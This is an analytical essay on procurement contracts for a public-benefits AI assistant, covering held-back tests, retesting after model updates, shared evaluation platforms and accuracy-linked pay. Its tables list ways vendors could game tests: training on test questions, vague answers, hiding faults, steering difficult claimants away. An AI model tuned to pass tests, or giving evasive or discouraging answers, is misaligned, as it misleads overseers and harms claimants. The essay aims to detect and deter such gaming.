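Large penalties can also lead inspectors to check less often. In the standard theory of inspection, the rate of cheating then stays the same despite the higher penalty. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) reviews this "paradox of penalties" and the laboratory evidence on it. In experiments, higher penalties reduced inspection but also discouraged cheating more than the theory predicts. An agency can guard against reduced inspection by writing the number of checks into the contract and setting aside money for them.

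### The criteria compared

Nobody has measured how much it costs AI vendors to game each kind of criterion. The ratings in the table are judgements, based partly on past cases involving engines, implants and chatbot leaderboards.

| Criterion | Likely route of gaming | Cost to the vendor | Chance of detection | Cost to the buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome, public questions | Train on the questions | Very low | Low without new questions | Low |
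| Outcome, held-back questions | Tune for tidy questions or give evasive answers | Moderate | Good if the agency retests | High |
| Outcome, sample of real use | Steer difficult claimants elsewhere | High | Good over a year | Moderate, with access to personal files |
| Training | Exaggerate the work, or undo it in later training | Low for vague claims, higher for countable facts | Low for the original developer, high for a small fine-tune | High |
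| Management | Fill in the records before an audit | Low | Low unless the auditor traces real errors | Moderate |
| Disclosure | Leave gaps or report only good results | Almost nothing | High for gaps, low for selective results | Low |

*Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026) supports the low rating for disclosure. It examined 39 completed copies of the GovAI FactSheet, a form on which vendors describe their AI products to public agencies. The form asks how the vendor measures performance and how well the product currently performs, but 21 of the 39 vendors gave no performance results. Others gave a single figure, such as "90% response accuracy based on internal testing", without describing the test data. These gaps were easy to see, but the agencies needed a rule that rejects incomplete forms.

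For a narrow task such as stating deadlines, the agency should rely mainly on a held-back test. The agency can mark the answers, the right answer doesn't depend on the vendor's opinion, and the test covers most of what the agency wants from that part of the assistant.

Rare but severe failures are much harder to deter with a test or a bonus. If the assistant gives disastrous advice once in 100,000 answers, a sample of 3,000 has only a 3% chance of including a case. With so little chance of detection, the penalty would have to exceed $1.6 million to stop a vendor from skipping a $50,000 precaution. In *Optimal Contracts with a Risk-Taking Agent*, Georgiadis, Barron and Swinkels describe taking on a small risk of disaster as a particularly insidious form of gaming that is difficult to prevent by monitoring. Management criteria, which require the vendor to look for such failures, and constraints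 on the product are more useful here. One example of such constraints, from *Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements* (2026), is that a case-handling system must let an official override every recommendation and must log both the recommendation and the final decision. The agency can check both features directly.

If the underlying model changes often, evidence about its training quickly becomes outdated, so the most useful combination is a duty to report changes and a new test of each version.

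A small buyer, such as a town with two caseworkers, can't write 1,000 questions for every contract. It would do better to use another agency's test results, mark a modest sample of its own residents' conversations, and refuse bids that leave the performance section blank. Even 100 answers, if none contained errors, would put the upper limit on the error rate at about 3%.

### Letting one kind of evidence check another

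The agency can use process evidence to target tests at likely weaknesses, but this gives the vendor a reason to hide them, since each fault it discloses makes the test harder. The agency can avoid this by testing disclosed faults separately and not counting them towards the limit of 20 errors. The vendor would have to repair these faults before launch, but would not lose the contract for disclosing them. It would be in breach if a serious fault it had not disclosed was found later and its records showed that it had known.

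The agency can also use tests to check a vendor's claims about its process. If the vendor's error log marks a fault as repaired, the agency can write five new questions about that fault and see whether the assistant still gets them wrong. If a quarter of the claimed repairs are false, a random sample of ten has a 94% chance of including at least one false claim. This makes the log harder to fake, because the assistant's behaviour has to match it.

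An agency could also hide how it will weight the parts of a test. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, studied a worker who knows which of two tasks is easier when the employer does not. If the pay formula is public, the worker concentrates on the easier task. If the employer will choose at random between two formulas, each favouring a different task, a risk-averse worker spreads effort more evenly. The benefits agency could announce that either housing errors or disability errors will count double, then choose between them at random after the vendor submits its final version.

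The vendor will want compensation for this risk. Ederer and colleagues prove that a transparent contract is better if the worker has no private knowledge of the tasks or cares little about risk, or if the employer doesn't need effort balanced across the tasks. A large developer with hundreds of contracts would hardly care about one lottery, while a small firm might care a great deal. For a public buyer, separate error limits for housing and disability benefits are probably fairer, but they require more questions because each benefit needs a sample large enough to judge on its own.

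### Retesting after an update

GSA's adopted clause combines a notice period with access for testing. A contractor that replaces a model must use reasonable efforts to let the agency use the new version alongside the old one (Zava, 2026, *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*). The minimum period is 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one.

This duty is weaker when another company controls the model. The contractor must then pass on the developer's notice within five business days and make best efforts to arrange access to the successor once it is available. The clause's seven-day deadline for reporting harmful changes begins only when the contractor identifies the change, so claimants may already have received bad answers.

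Zava gives an example of how much time a buyer might have. On 30 September 2026, Anthropic announced that it would retire a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November, which gave customers 61 days. OpenAI planned to shut down its Evals dashboard, a tool for testing models, also on 30 November. A customer that relied on the dashboard would have had to replace it while testing a new model.

A full retest with 1,000 questions takes 200 hours if each question takes ten minutes to prepare and each answer two minutes to mark. For a minor update, the agency could use 300 new questions and allow up to ten errors, which would take 60 hours. An assistant with a true error rate of 2% would pass about 96% of the time, while one whose rate had risen to 5% would fail almost 90% of the time. The short test would miss smaller declines, so the agency would still need to sample real use.

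*The urban right to AI* (2026) recommends that contracts for AI in public spaces provide for version control and periodic review, and define the events that would lead the city to withdraw a system. An agency that retests an assistant also needs to decide in advance what claimants will use if it fails, such as the previous version or a telephone line.

### Shared tests

Agencies could reduce the cost by testing together. The US government has begun to do this through USAi, a GSA platform where agencies can try out and compare AI models. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation agreed to support the platform's evaluation work, according to NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science*. MeriTalk's *GSA NIST launch AI evaluation standards partnership* reports that GSA expects the partnership to avoid duplicated effort and lower costs. More than 25 agencies were using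 USAi by June 2026, and GSA planned to add 16 more by the end of the year (Bordoloi, 2026, *GSA Plans to Expand AI Evaluation Platform to 16 More Federal Agencies*). The platform was free at first, but GovWin IQ's *The Latest Federal AI Developments Impacting Contractors* reports that GSA will start charging for it.

Sharing a test also makes gaming it more profitable. In their study of cars, Reynaert and Sallee assume that gaming has a fixed cost, so a carmaker pays the same to prepare for a test however many cars it sells. Suppose an AI vendor would spend $300,000 to tune a model to a test, and passing falsely is worth $100,000 per agency. The vendor would lose money by gaming one agency's private test, but would bring in $1 million for the same $300,000 if ten agencies shared the test.

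Agencies can share software, marking guides and trained markers without sharing a fixed set of questions. They could also pool their questions and draw a new random selection for each test, as long as they keep adding new ones. A shared test is most useful for qualities that matter everywhere, such as whether a model's answers indicate uncertainty. It can't replace local questions, because a model's score on federal rules is a poor predictor of how accurately it will answer questions about a city's housing deadlines.

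### Paying for results in use

The agency can tie part of the fee to the assistant's accuracy with real claimants. Reynaert and Sallee similarly argue for taxing fuel instead of regulating cars by their laboratory ratings. Drivers pay more tax if their car burns more fuel than its rating suggests, so buyers have a reason to avoid cars with false ratings.

Suppose a fifth of the annual fee depends on the error rate in a random sample of 3,000 real answers. The vendor receives all of it if the rate is 1% or less and none if it is 3% or more, and the payment falls linearly in between. A gradual scale is better than a single cut-off, which would encourage a vendor that narrowly misses it to gamble on an erratic version that might pass by luck.

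Chance still affects the measured error rate. If an assistant's true error rate is 2%, the measured rate will usually fall between 1.5% and 2.5%, which moves the vendor's total fee by up to 5% in either direction. A firm with a 10% profit margin could lose half its profit through bad luck. That risk is one reason to keep the variable part of the fee small. Another is that the vendor may neglect whatever the markers don't count.

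### Clauses for the benefits assistant

The following clauses combine these ideas. A hostile reader at the vendor's office would look for ways around each of them.

| Clause | How a vendor might game it | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| **Accuracy.** On 1,000 held-back questions from recent enquiries, at most 20 answers may misstate a rule, amount or deadline, and at most 50 may fail to answer. | Give vague answers such as "you may qualify", which are neither false nor refusals. | Count an answer as a failure to answer if the claimant could not act on it. |
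| **Referral.** The assistant shall not advise anyone against applying. It shall refer such cases to a caseworker and log the referral. | Discourage people indirectly, for example by telling them that most applicants are refused. | Include borderline cases in the test, and review conversations that claimants abandon. |
| **Known faults.** Before the test, the vendor shall list every serious fault it knows of. The agency will test these separately. | Avoid looking for faults, or bury the serious ones among hundreds of trivial ones. | Require a list of the tests the vendor ran, and a ranking of the 20 worst faults. |
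| **Repairs.** Each quarter, the agency will choose ten faults that the vendor has marked as repaired and ask five new questions about each. | Mark only easy faults as repaired and leave the rest open. | Set a deadline for each serious fault, and add faults from the agency's own sample. |
| **Changes.** The vendor shall give 30 days' access to a new version and shall not switch until it passes a retest. | Describe an ordinary update as an urgent security fix. | Allow urgent fixes, but test them within ten working days and restore the old version if they fail and it is safe to do so. |
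| **Payment.** A fifth of the annual fee depends on 3,000 randomly chosen real answers. | Send difficult claimants to the telephone line, so that the sample contains mostly easy questions. | Include referred conversations in the sample, and mark unnecessary referrals as errors. |
| **Signature.** A senior officer shall sign for the test results, the models used and all training after the developer's release. | Sign a list that is true but incomplete. | Make the officer certify that the list is complete after reasonable inquiry. |

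Some of the repairs conflict. The payment clause penalises unnecessary referrals, which could make the vendor reluctant to refer someone who needs a caseworker. The agency should therefore treat missed referrals as far worse than unnecessary ones. Vendors will probably also find loopholes the agency has missed, so it should keep the right to revise the marking guide once a year. It should give notice of any revision and adjust the price if the revision makes the work harder.

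The referral clause is the easiest for a vendor to undermine without leaving evidence, because claimants who give up seldom complain. The agency could call 50 claimants each quarter, with their consent, and ask whether they applied.

### Cost, delay and small vendors

With the assumptions above, and three finalists for the contract, the agency's work in the first year would be roughly as follows.

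| Task | Hours |
|---|---|
| Prepare 1,000 questions and mark three finalists | 267 |
| Retest the winner with new questions | 200 |
| Full retests after two major updates | 400 |
| Short retests after two minor updates | 120 |
| Mark 3,000 real answers | 100 |
| Check claimed repairs every quarter | 40 |
| **Total** | **1,127** |

This is about two-thirds of a full-time post, not counting disputes or time spent looking up claimants' files. That is affordable for a $4 million order but far too much for a $50,000 one. A smaller buyer could keep the sample of real answers, the duty to report changes and the signature, and rely on other agencies for the acceptance test.

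Testing also causes delay. An agency that has to approve every change might leave a security flaw open for weeks, which is why the changes clause makes an exception for urgent fixes. When a developer retires the old model, it sets a deadline that neither the agency nor a small vendor can extend. The best protection is to test a possible replacement before anyone needs it.

Vendors that build on other companies' models have the strongest complaint. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement told GSA that the agency's June draft could have a "chilling effect" on contractors' use of AI. The draft would have required contractors to certify within 30 days of award whether the model had been configured to comply with foreign laws or policies, information that developers typically don't reveal to their customers. The coalition proposed a safe harbour under which a contractor would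 not be liable for a breach caused by a developer's refusal to cooperate.

Excusing a contractor when the developer refuses to cooperate is reasonable for facts that only the developer knows. Extending this excuse to every duty, as the coalition proposed, would reward contractors for choosing the most secretive developer. The agency could accept "the developer will not tell us" as an answer about training and still enforce the accuracy limit, which the contractor can test for itself. It could also pay each finalist a fixed sum for taking part in the test, so that a small firm doesn't bear the whole cost of a bid it may lose.
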